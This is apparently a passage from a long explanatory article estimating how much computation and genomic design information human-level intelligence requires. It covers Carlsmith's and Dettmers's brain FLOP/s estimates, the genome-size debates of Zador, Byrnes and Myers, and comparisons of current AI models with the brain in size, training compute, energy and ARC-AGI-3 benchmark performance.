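The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane. Its basic form treats the neuron as a single compartment without branches. Eugene Izhikevich designed his model to produce the same kinds of firing patterns with about 1% of the computation. Carlsmith thinks that even the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require, so he uses it as his upper estimate. His range for firing is therefore also 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

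The evidence that simple models are enough is mixed. For cells in the retina, the layer of the eye that first processes images, Markus Meister reported a simple model whose predictions correlated 80% with the real responses. The cells' responses to repeated showings of the same film correlated only 85–90% with each other, so the model came close to the best possible score. But another simple model, tested on neurons in a laboratory dish, predicted 81.6% of the spikes of one type of neuron and only 59.6% of the spikes of another. Researchers can't record all of a neuron's inputs in a living brain, so they don't know how well any model would do there.

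Learning adds an unknown amount of computation, because nobody knows how the brain learns. In artificial networks, training by gradient descent requires a backward pass that takes about as much computation as the forward pass, roughly doubling the total. Simpler rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse based on the activity of the neurons on either side, may take 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Some other changes are too slow to add much. In adult mice, only 3–5% of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps that hold many of the synapses, appeared or disappeared over two weeks.

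Carlsmith therefore thinks 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse would probably cover learning too. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, suggested that the brain might also adjust its ion channels as it learns. A brain has far more ion channels than synapses, so this could push the total above Carlsmith's range.

Brain cells also communicate through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that drift to whole groups of cells, but a nerve ending may fire about 400 times before it releases one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses only about 3% as much energy. Carlsmith doubts that neuropeptides or glia would add much to the brain's total computation.

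Gap junctions, which pass current directly from one cell to another, are harder to dismiss. A model may have to update them every millisecond, so one gap junction could take as much computation as 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts seem to think they play only a minor role in processing information.

### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

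Another method starts with a task that part of the brain performs and a machine can already do, then scales up the computation required to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina's job was to detect edges and motion, which he thought would take 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so his method gives an estimate of 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second.

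The retina does more than Moravec assumed, though. Its output adapts to different lighting and partly anticipates motion. Deep networks trained to predict that output seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate. Scaled up to the whole brain, that gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s. Moravec's figure covers only part of what the retina does, but the networks may also use far more operations than the task requires.

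In the summary of his Open Philanthropy report, Carlsmith also gives an example based on image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and at that speed the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s. Suppose that fully matching people would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Matching the whole brain would then take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

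Carlsmith calls his estimates of these two quantities "very made-up", and other values he considers give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. The method can't set a firm upper or lower limit. It is a useful check on the count of spikes, because a result far above 10^17 would have suggested that the count left out something important.

An estimate from physics is closer to an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation erases eight bits, this allows about 10^21 operations a second. With the multiplier circuits in digital computers of 2020, the figure would be about 10^19.

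This limits what an ordinary computer could do with the brain's power supply. It doesn't strictly limit what a computer would need to match the brain, because in theory a machine can carry out complicated calculations while erasing few bits. If the brain worked that way, imitating it with ordinary operations might take more than 10^21 a second. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy that physics allows. If that ratio held for all the brain's energy use, the brain would handle only about 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second.

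The last method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each spike at a synapse as one step along a connection in a network and estimated that the brain makes 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 such steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers could do about 500 to 600 FLOP for each step, so a brain with the same ratio would do 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, instead compared the brain with a single V100, a graphics processor that does about 10^14 FLOP/s, and thought the brain's capacity for communication was no better.

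Both arguments rely on the assumption that brains divide their resources between communication and calculation as computers do. This may not be true, since neurons and chips have very different resource requirements. Carlsmith did not check these estimates in detail and gives them little weight.

### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These are personal judgements, and he emphasises that neuroscientists have no consensus on how much computation the brain performs. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer could already do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

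A computer fast enough to simulate a brain may still have too little memory. When Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, storing the strengths of all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every time step.

Speed also doesn't help if nobody knows what to simulate. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating all of them with the Hodgkin–Huxley model would take about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which is trivial for a modern computer. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

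### How complicated is one neuron?

Much of the uncertainty about how much computation a neuron performs comes from its dendrites, the branches that receive most of its inputs. Simple models add up all the inputs at the cell body, but real dendrites can produce their own spikes, and inputs that arrive close together can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. NMDA receptors, proteins found at many synapses, contribute to this by letting more charged particles into the cell when other inputs have already raised the voltage.

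Beniaguev and colleagues measured how complicated this makes a neuron, in an experiment that Carlsmith discusses at length. They fed random inputs into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex. They then trained an artificial network to predict the model's voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each to predict them well.

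The network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. For a random millisecond with a spike and another without, its predicted spike probability would be higher for the first about 99% of the time. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to approximate it.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network would need. For each millisecond, the first layer multiplies 1,278 inputs at 35 time steps by separate weights for each of its 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers add 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so modeling one neuron takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and modeling 100 billion neurons takes about 2 × 10^21.

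Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper limit, since a much smaller one might do the same job. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that their networks nearly reached their best performance with four layers. Removing three layers would save only about a fifth of the computation, because most of it happens in the first layer.

But nearly all of the first layer's multiplications are by zero, since most synapses receive no spike in any given millisecond. If each synapse receives one spike a second, a program that skips the zeros needs fewer than 6,000 of the 5.7 million multiplications. With both reductions, the total for the brain falls to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is still about 3,000 times the top of Carlsmith's main range.

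A less exact prediction takes a much smaller network. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 experiment in which Poirazi and Mel used a two-layer network, with one layer for the dendrites and one for the cell body, to predict the average firing rate of a pyramidal neuron model. This network explained 94% of the variation, while a single-layer network explained 82%. The computation needed to imitate a neuron therefore depends on whether the brain relies on the exact time of every spike or only on the average rate.

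Carlsmith guesses that the firing rate is enough in many parts of the brain but not all. In one large simulation, adding a single spike completely changed the pattern of firing within half a second. Real brains work despite their noise, so most thought probably doesn't depend on the exact timing of each spike. Some senses do rely on precise timing. Barn owls, for example, use it to tell which direction a sound comes from.

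Dario Amodei, then another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, gave a reason to expect that imitating dendrites takes little extra computation. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and deciding whether the total is high enough for the neuron to fire takes perhaps 10 more. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own threshold before passing on the result. The neuron can then respond to much more complicated patterns, but the computation rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, they can't have more branching points than inputs, which limits the extra computation.

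This argument works best for a model that updates every input at every time step. If a model skips silent synapses but has to update 100 branches every millisecond, the branches could require hundreds of times more computation than the synapses. Spikes that travel back into the dendrites also complicate the argument.

A neuron may not be as capable as a deep network, even if predicting the neuron takes one. Similarly, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but nobody could use a hurricane to do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real cortical neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do this.

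But single neurons can do more than the simplest models of them can. *Dendrites and Efficiency* reports that calcium channels let some dendrites compute "exclusive or", which means responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. Researchers had thought this required a multilayer network, because no single unit that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold can do it.

### How Dettmers reached 10^21

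Dettmers multiplied four quantities to estimate the brain's computing power at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, almost two million times the practical speed of the fastest computer of 2013. He considered this a lower bound. He thought dendritic spikes make a single neuron similar to a whole convolutional network.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion |
| Updates per second | 200 |
| Synapses per neuron, each at 5 recent time steps | 10,000 × 5 |
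| Dendritic branches per neuron, each at 5 recent time steps | 250 × 5 |

Multiplying the last two rows means counting a separate operation for every combination of a synapse and a branch in the same neuron, and for every combination of their recent time steps. This comes to 62.5 million operations each time a neuron updates.

Critics have objected that most of these combinations don't correspond to anything a neuron does. Each synapse is on one branch and affects distant branches only through that branch's overall activity. A computer can work out the effect of each synapse on its own branch and then combine the branch totals. That takes about 10,000 + 250 operations instead of 10,000 × 250, or about 244 times fewer.

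The computer can also store the neuron's current state and update it as new inputs arrive, instead of comparing every recent moment with every other. This could reduce the computation by another factor of 25. These two changes reduce Dettmers's total to about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Skipping silent synapses would reduce it further.

Dettmers and Carlsmith largely agree on the number of synapses. At 10,000 synapses for each of 86 billion neurons, the brain has 8.6 × 10^14, which is within Carlsmith's range. If each synapse received one spike a second and each spike took one operation, the total would be 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a million times less than Dettmers's figure. The difference comes almost entirely from how often each assumes a synapse is updated and how many operations he counts per update. The objections leave little support for treating 10^21 FLOP/s as a minimum, though they don't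 prove that the lower figure is right.

Dettmers modelled neurons with convolution, though he knew of methods that need much less computation. Brain simulations usually track the flow of charged particles with differential equations, which a computer can solve approximately in small steps. He accepted that this is efficient, and accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He chose convolution because engineers can train a convolutional network to store something like memories. That is a reason to build a model with convolution, but it doesn't show that the brain itself performs that much computation.

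Even convolution can take less computation than he assumed. For the Purkinje neurons of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, he used a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5, which takes 50,000 multiplications for each output. Certain filters can be applied one dimension at a time with the same result, which would take about 1,015 multiplications for a filter of this size. He also wrote that a two-dimensional convolution is the same as two one-dimensional convolutions in a row, but this is true only of those filters.

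### Could a machine manage with less?

Dettmers called his figure a lower bound because it leaves out much of the biology, including glia, electrical synapses, and the proteins and genes that change how a neuron responds. A human cell contains about 10 billion proteins, and simulating them all would take an enormous amount of computation. But many of these processes are slow, and Dettmers wrote that the cell's biological machinery is especially good at responding to demands that last from minutes to hours. If a computer used a million FLOP per neuron once a minute to work out the effects of changes in the neuron's genes, this would add less than 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

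He also argued that it is naive to expect a machine to manage with much less computing power than the brain. Brains use a lot of energy, and he noted that animals have about as many neurons as their diet can support, so evolution should have made brains as efficient as possible. This is a good reason to think that neurons use energy economically, but it doesn't show that a computer needs as many operations as it would take to simulate them, because selection for energy efficiency needn't make neurons easy to simulate.

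Simulating how something works often takes far more computation than doing the same job. A chip can multiply two numbers in one operation, but a program that simulates the chip's logic gates needs thousands of operations to get the same answer. Judging the brain by its speed at arithmetic would instead underestimate it. A person with pencil and paper may need several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, which a laptop can do billions of times a second, but that doesn't mean a laptop has the power of billions of brains.

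Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body amount to taking logarithms, adding and multiplying. A computer could do these calculations directly, without simulating the currents that produce them.

In crabs and related animals, a circuit of about 30 neurons produces the rhythms that move the stomach muscles. Simulations of part of this circuit have produced similar rhythms with very different synapse strengths and neuron properties, so a machine could produce the rhythm without exactly copying any one animal's circuit. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that some of its biological detail helps it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most computer models can't do. A simpler substitute may therefore produce the main rhythm but lack an ability the animal needs.

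The speed of simulating a neuron also depends greatly on the method. The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed neuron model it imitated and produced nearly the same output. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes another trained network that reproduces the effects of NMDA receptors, including the extra response when two inputs arrive close together.

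Simulating the brain in more detail can take vastly more computation. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a simulation would need 10^15 FLOP/s if it modelled only populations of neurons, and 10^43 if it modelled the random behaviour of individual molecules. The brain does the same work whichever model researchers choose, so the computation needed to simulate it can't by itself show how much computation thinking requires.

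Dettmers considered a similar argument, which he associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that aeroplanes fly better than birds in many ways and their flight is much simpler to describe. Dettmers saw some truth in this, but asked how anyone could know which of a neuron's details are safe to leave out. Similarly, Stephen Larson, who works on the project to simulate *C. elegans*, advised Carlsmith to plan for the case that needs the most computation while the answer is unknown. That is sensible for someone buying a computer for a brain simulation, but it doesn't make that case the most likely.

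Dettmers objected that nobody can falsify the claim that better algorithms than the brain's exist, because people can prove it only by finding one. A single machine that did everything people can do with fewer than 10^21 FLOP/s would refute his own lower bound. But nobody knows how to prove the bound, because that would require ruling out every program that needs less computation to do what people do.

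## What the genome says about how much must be designed

How fast a computer has to run and how long its program has to be are separate questions. A program of a few lines can run for years on a supercomputer, calculating digits of π. Similarly, a brain performs an enormous amount of computation, but it grows from a single fertilised egg. The length of the genome, the egg's DNA, gives a rough idea of how long the brain's starting design is.

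### Too short to list the wiring

DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides. They come in four kinds, so each can store two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the genome's capacity with the length of a full list of the brain's connections. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits. With 1,000 connections per neuron, or 10^14 in total, the list would take

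$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

or about 460 terabytes. This is about 620,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador puts the gap at a million or more, which is slightly higher than his own figures imply.)

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. If each neuron could connect only to the 100,000 neurons nearest to it, each entry would take 17 bits, and the list would still be almost 300,000 times too long. Recording the strength of each connection would take a few more bits per entry.

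For a very small nervous system, however, the genome can be large enough to list every connection. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* can hold about 200 million bits. A table showing which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which needs only 302 × 302 bits, or about 91,000, so the genome could hold the table about 2,000 times over. The wiring is in fact largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

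The human genome has to supply rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of connections. Such rules can be very short: "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Under a slightly more complicated rule, a neuron might connect only to cells with a particular molecule on their surface. But researchers disagree about what the brain's rules contain.

### A general learner with a short design

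One view is that the brain is mainly a learning system, because learning can supply the detail that the genome has no room for. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, meaning that the signals these regions send out are no more useful than random ones until the regions have learned something. They include the cortex and striatum, which together make up about 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum, about 10%. Byrnes thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus are useful from birth.

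A brain region that learns from scratch still needs innate rules for changing its connections, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how quickly each part learns. Similarly, engineers choose an artificial network's layers and training method, but training finds the weights. In a stronger version of this view, the brain is a universal learning machine, with almost nothing innate except the learning machinery, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits.

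Byrnes bases part of his case on the size of the genome. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in many different ways. The genome has only about one bit for every eight of these cells, so it is hard to see how it could specify each cell's connections. Byrnes thinks the fine details of this wiring are random, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. If granule cells combine signals at random, other neurons have to learn which combinations are useful.

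Byrnes also thinks that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. That region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, like those in the visual cortex, though it didn't work quite as well. This result is easier to explain if both regions start with similar learning rules.

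Newborn babies are a less direct test. By three months, a baby has had about four million waking seconds of experience, and learning may begin in the womb, so even very early abilities may not be innate. Byrnes is confident in his hypothesis but unsure how many neuroscientists share it. Psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think the mind has many innate modules, would probably reject it.

If Byrnes is right, AGI developers mostly need to find a good learning algorithm, which he expects to be much simpler than anything it learns. They would also need to decide what the algorithm should learn. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which endorses his division of the brain, points out that the mostly hardwired part sets the goals and rewards for the rest.

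### Instincts in the wiring rules

Zador thinks the genome's rules contain much more than a way to learn. Many animals can do complicated things too soon after birth to have learned them. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, and that innate wiring also helps animals learn quickly.

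Zador contrasts this with artificial networks that start from random weights. One system for answering questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. To get that many, a child would have to ask a question roughly every three seconds, day and night, for a year. He argues that training has to replace both evolution and childhood learning, so comparing it only with what a child learns is misleading.

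Byrnes objects that Zador doesn't consider whether the cortex and the brainstem might differ. An animal could have many instincts in its brainstem and still have a cortex that learns from scratch. A mouse, for example, has a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away. Byrnes also imagines a bird that is born able to recognise a good song but has to learn by trial and error how to sing one, so its song would be innate in one sense but learned in another.

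The deer mouse evidence shows that the mice inherit a way of digging, but not which part of the brain is responsible or whether practice contributes, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. The genome calculation doesn't settle it either, because it limits the total length of the rules, not the share that goes to instincts.

### Compressing a network into a smaller one

Zador's laboratory tested whether short rules can encode a skill. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) gave each unit in an artificial network a binary label. A second, much smaller network took the labels of two units and calculated the strength of the connection between them. By doing this for every pair, it could produce all the large network's connection strengths, much as a genome produces a brain's wiring.

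Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network on a task for a while, then trained the small one to approximate the resulting weights. These approximate weights became the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, the researchers tested how well the large network performed with only the weights it got from the small one.

| Task | Weights in large network | Compression | Score before further training | Score of a fully trained network |
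|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

With random weights, the large network would score about 10% on each task. In the video game BeamRider, a network kept almost all its skill after about 3,500-fold compression.

Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah ran. After ordinary training, it often moved strangely, tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. When its network started from compressed weights, the cheetah ran normally, even with only 4.9-fold compression, and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. The researchers think short rules favour simple solutions that also work in new conditions.

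But a better start didn't always mean faster learning. On the photographs, the compressed network started ahead but then improved at the same rate as one that started from random weights. Weights compressed from the digits task slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. The experiments are therefore better evidence that short rules can contain skills than that such rules make animals learn faster.

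The compression was also far below the 620,000-fold that the human brain would need. Larger networks might allow greater compression, because doubling the number of units adds only one digit to each label. In an article from the team's institution, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Alexei Koulakov said the method had not reached the level of natural abilities.

For an engineer, the more serious limitation is that the small network learned its rules from a large network that was already learning the task. Evolution can't shape genes this way, because an animal's learning doesn't change the DNA it passes on. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their method is biologically unrealistic.

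### What the genome leaves out

The futurist Ray Kurzweil used the genome to argue that the brain's design is simple enough for engineers to handle. According to a report quoted in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, by the biologist PZ Myers, Kurzweil estimated that the genome would compress to 50 million bytes. He estimated that about half of this, 25 million bytes, was for the brain, equivalent to about a million lines of code. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes his claim that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears".

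Myers objected that the brain's design isn't in the genome. DNA specifies proteins and the conditions under which cells make them, but the brain forms through interactions between billions of cells and their surroundings. For example, the protein RHEB is only 184 amino acids long, so its sequence takes very little code. But its role in the brain depends on its interactions with other proteins, and biologists had to discover those interactions by experiment.

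Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that Kurzweil and Myers agree that nobody can reverse engineer the brain from the genome. Kurzweil said he had meant only to estimate how much information the brain's design contains. In a second reply, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers argued that the genome can't provide that estimate either, because growth and experience keep adding information. Similarly, nobody can work out the length of Microsoft Word by counting the transistors in a computer chip.

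This objection is a good one if the question is how much an adult brain contains. No genome contains the vocabulary of English. If, as Bartol and colleagues' estimate suggests, each of 10^14 synapses stores 4.7 bits, an adult brain can hold about 60 terabytes, or 80,000 times the genome's capacity. A machine with a short design would likewise need a lot of experience or training data.

But interactions between cells don't make the design longer if they follow from the genome, the egg and the laws of chemistry. Similarly, a short program can produce any number of digits of π, even though the digits look patternless. Random events during growth do add information that isn't in the genome. Myers points out that every pyramidal neuron is unique and that these differences matter. An engineer would have to provide a process that produces useful differences, but wouldn't have to specify each neuron.

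A stronger objection is that the genome needs a cell to read it. A compressed file needs a program to unpack it, so a fair measure of the file's length includes that program. Otherwise one could "compress" *Hamlet* to a single bit by storing the whole play in the unpacking program.

*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) makes a similar comparison with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a short code and then reconstructs the data from it. Evolution does the compressing, the genome is the code, and the cells of the embryo are the decoder. The embryo also has to build new decoders as it grows. The paper also describes another school of thought, developmental systems theory, which treats the genome as only one of several inherited resources, along with the egg cell, the environment and, in some species, culture.

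It is hard to say how much information the egg adds. It probably contains no separate plan of the brain, since much of its machinery does jobs that every cell needs. Still, the genome's capacity of 750 megabytes is not a strict upper limit on the whole design. A longer genome also doesn't mean a more sophisticated brain. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as a human's.

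The genome is also written for cells, not computers. To use it directly as a program, a computer would have to simulate the chemistry of a growing embryo, which would take an enormous amount of computation. Hiesinger argues in *The Self-Assembling Brain* that growth takes time and energy and has no shortcuts. Engineers might write equivalent rules in a form that suits computers, but we can't tell from the genome how long those rules would be.

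### The cost of finding a short design

A short design can be very hard to find, just as a short secret key can be. Evolution produced the human genome without trying every possibility, but Zador writes that it acted on countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that repeating such a search on a computer meant simulating the brains of one quadrillion animals, each for a one-year life at 10^12 FLOP/s. This would take about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, or about 2.5 billion years on the Fugaku supercomputer at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Simulating the animals' bodies and surroundings as well would take even longer. But the result changes in proportion to each assumption, so if the brains needed only a thousandth as much computation, the time would fall to 2.5 million years.

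Engineers can also search more efficiently than evolution. An animal's number of offspring depends on all its genes at once, so it gives little information about which ones helped. Backpropagation computes a separate correction for every weight, which is why Shuvaev and colleagues used it instead of simulating evolution.

Engineers can copy some of what evolution found, too. Byrnes suggests taking the brain's large-scale layout from neuroscience and leaving out parts that AGI doesn't need. He thinks these may include the whole cerebellum, since people can live independently and hold a job without it. The technology company Cognizant describes an attempt to recover the rules of growth by training a model to reproduce maps of a mouse brain's connections. If such work succeeds, engineers could start from rules that evolution has already tested.

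Zador also thinks that evolution had done most of its searching before humans appeared. The first vertebrates lived about 500 million years ago, and the neocortex had its basic organisation by about 100 million years ago. Modern humans have existed for only a few hundred thousand years. He infers that language and reasoning may be relatively easy to add to a brain like a mouse's, and that AI should aim for mouse-level intelligence first. However, evolution may have added them quickly because of luck, and engineers may not have to follow evolution's order. Language models have learned to write and solve mathematical problems without first learning to build a nest or stalk prey.

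## Today's AI systems compared with the brain in size and ability

The brain shows how much machinery is enough for human-level intelligence. Current AI systems can help show whether a machine needs that much, and whether the same amount is enough with a different program. If a machine much smaller than a brain could do everything people do, brain-like scale would be unnecessary. If a machine larger than a brain couldn't, the problem would more likely be its program than its size. Whether today's large models are smaller or larger than a brain depends partly on what one counts. They have fewer connections, but training them takes far more text and energy than a person's upbringing, and probably more computation.

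### Parameters and synapses

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, most of them connection weights. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its model Mistral Large 4. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, roughly 100 to 1,000 times as many. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many small sub-networks. Each token passes through only a few of them, so the model uses 52 billion of its parameters, about 5%, for any one token.

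A parameter isn't equivalent to a synapse, though. At 16 bits per parameter, a common choice, this model would take up about 2.1 terabytes. By Bartol and colleagues' estimate, 10^14 synapses hold about 60 terabytes. The brain is therefore about 28 times as large as the model by storage, compared with 95 times by number of connections.

A network can also use the same parameter in many places. A convolutional network can look for an edge at 1,000 positions in a picture by applying one filter of nine weights 1,000 times. A brain can't reuse a synapse at another position, so it would need 9,000 synapses. Transformers also apply the same weights to every token.

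Synapses also have the advantage of being able to change while the brain is working, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Brain cells are much more diverse than the units of an artificial network, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) emphasises.

Running such a model takes less computation than its size suggests. Each active parameter needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so Mistral Large 4 needs about 10^11 FLOP per token. At 100 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone talks, that makes 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's main range for the brain. (This leaves out the work of attention, which grows with the length of the text.)

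### Elephants, pilot whales and ravens

Comparing animals also tests how much brain size matters. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human brain, but most of them are in the cerebellum, where the typical neuron has only a few synapses. The elephant's cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion neurons, roughly a third as many as the human cortex has.

Humans don't have the most cortical neurons either. The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion, more than twice as many as a person. Pilot whales mature faster than people, so they have less time to learn before adulthood, and they have few opportunities to make or use tools in the open ocean. They may also have abilities that researchers don't know how to test.

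A small brain can support some abilities that people associate with large ones. Ravens can use tools and plan ahead, but a raven's brain has perhaps a fiftieth of the storage capacity of a human's, not much more than a cat's.

Brain size still matters among closely related species. The human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain that has grown about four times as large as one would expect from human body size. Humans also have an unusually long childhood in which to learn, and language, which lets adults pass on what earlier generations discovered. An adult who can do algebra has had years of teaching, so the sufficiency bound covers a brain together with an upbringing. Language models get some of the same benefit by training on what people have written.

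### A lifetime of computation

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 10^24 FLOP in 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 500 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on the brain's assumed speed.

| Assumed speed of the brain | FLOP in 10^9 seconds | Training run compared with the brain |
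|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 | 50,000 times as much |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | 500 times as much |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 | 5 times as much |
| 10^21 FLOP/s (Dettmers) | 10^30 | 1/2,000 as much |

On any estimate in Carlsmith's main range for the brain, the training run took more computation than a brain performs in three decades. The two would be equal if the brain ran at 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Unless the true figure is well above that, too little training computation is unlikely to explain what current systems still can't do.

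The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machines because, as Zador argued, their training has to replace evolution as well as childhood. On the other hand, a company can train a model once and copy the weights to thousands of computers, whereas every child has to learn to read separately.

### Training data and energy

People learn language from much less text than language models do. The 2022 language model Chinchilla trained on roughly 10^13 bits of text. A person takes in perhaps 6 × 10^10 bits of language in 30 years, less than a hundredth as much. But a person's senses may deliver 10^16 bits in total over the same period, a thousand times more than Chinchilla's text. Much of this is repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. These figures are very rough, and nobody knows how much sight and touch help a child learn what words mean.

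Energy use is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on the brain's speed in FLOP/s. At 20 watts, a brain uses 2 × 10^10 joules in 10^9 seconds, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. If a computer chip does 10^15 FLOP/s and draws 1,000 watts, including its share of the cooling, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 140 million kilowatt-hours, roughly 25,000 times the brain's total. The chip figures are only an illustration, and real chips rarely run at full speed, which would increase the energy needed for training.

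This matters most for robots. Ignoring the motors, a one-kilowatt-hour battery would run the imaginary chip for one hour or a brain for 50. A language model in a data centre can use as much energy in minutes as a brain uses in a lifetime, if its owner is willing to pay, but a robot has to carry its power supply or stay in contact with a computer elsewhere.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a system can learn something new without instructions, using turn-based games that involve no language and require no specialist knowledge (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Players must explore, work out the aim and the rules, and plan a series of moves. In the foundation's tests, people solved every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

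By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

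Someone who forgot everything between moves except a few written notes would also play badly. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar improvement for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The weights were the same in both harnesses, so a system's ability depends on its access to its own earlier work as well as its size.

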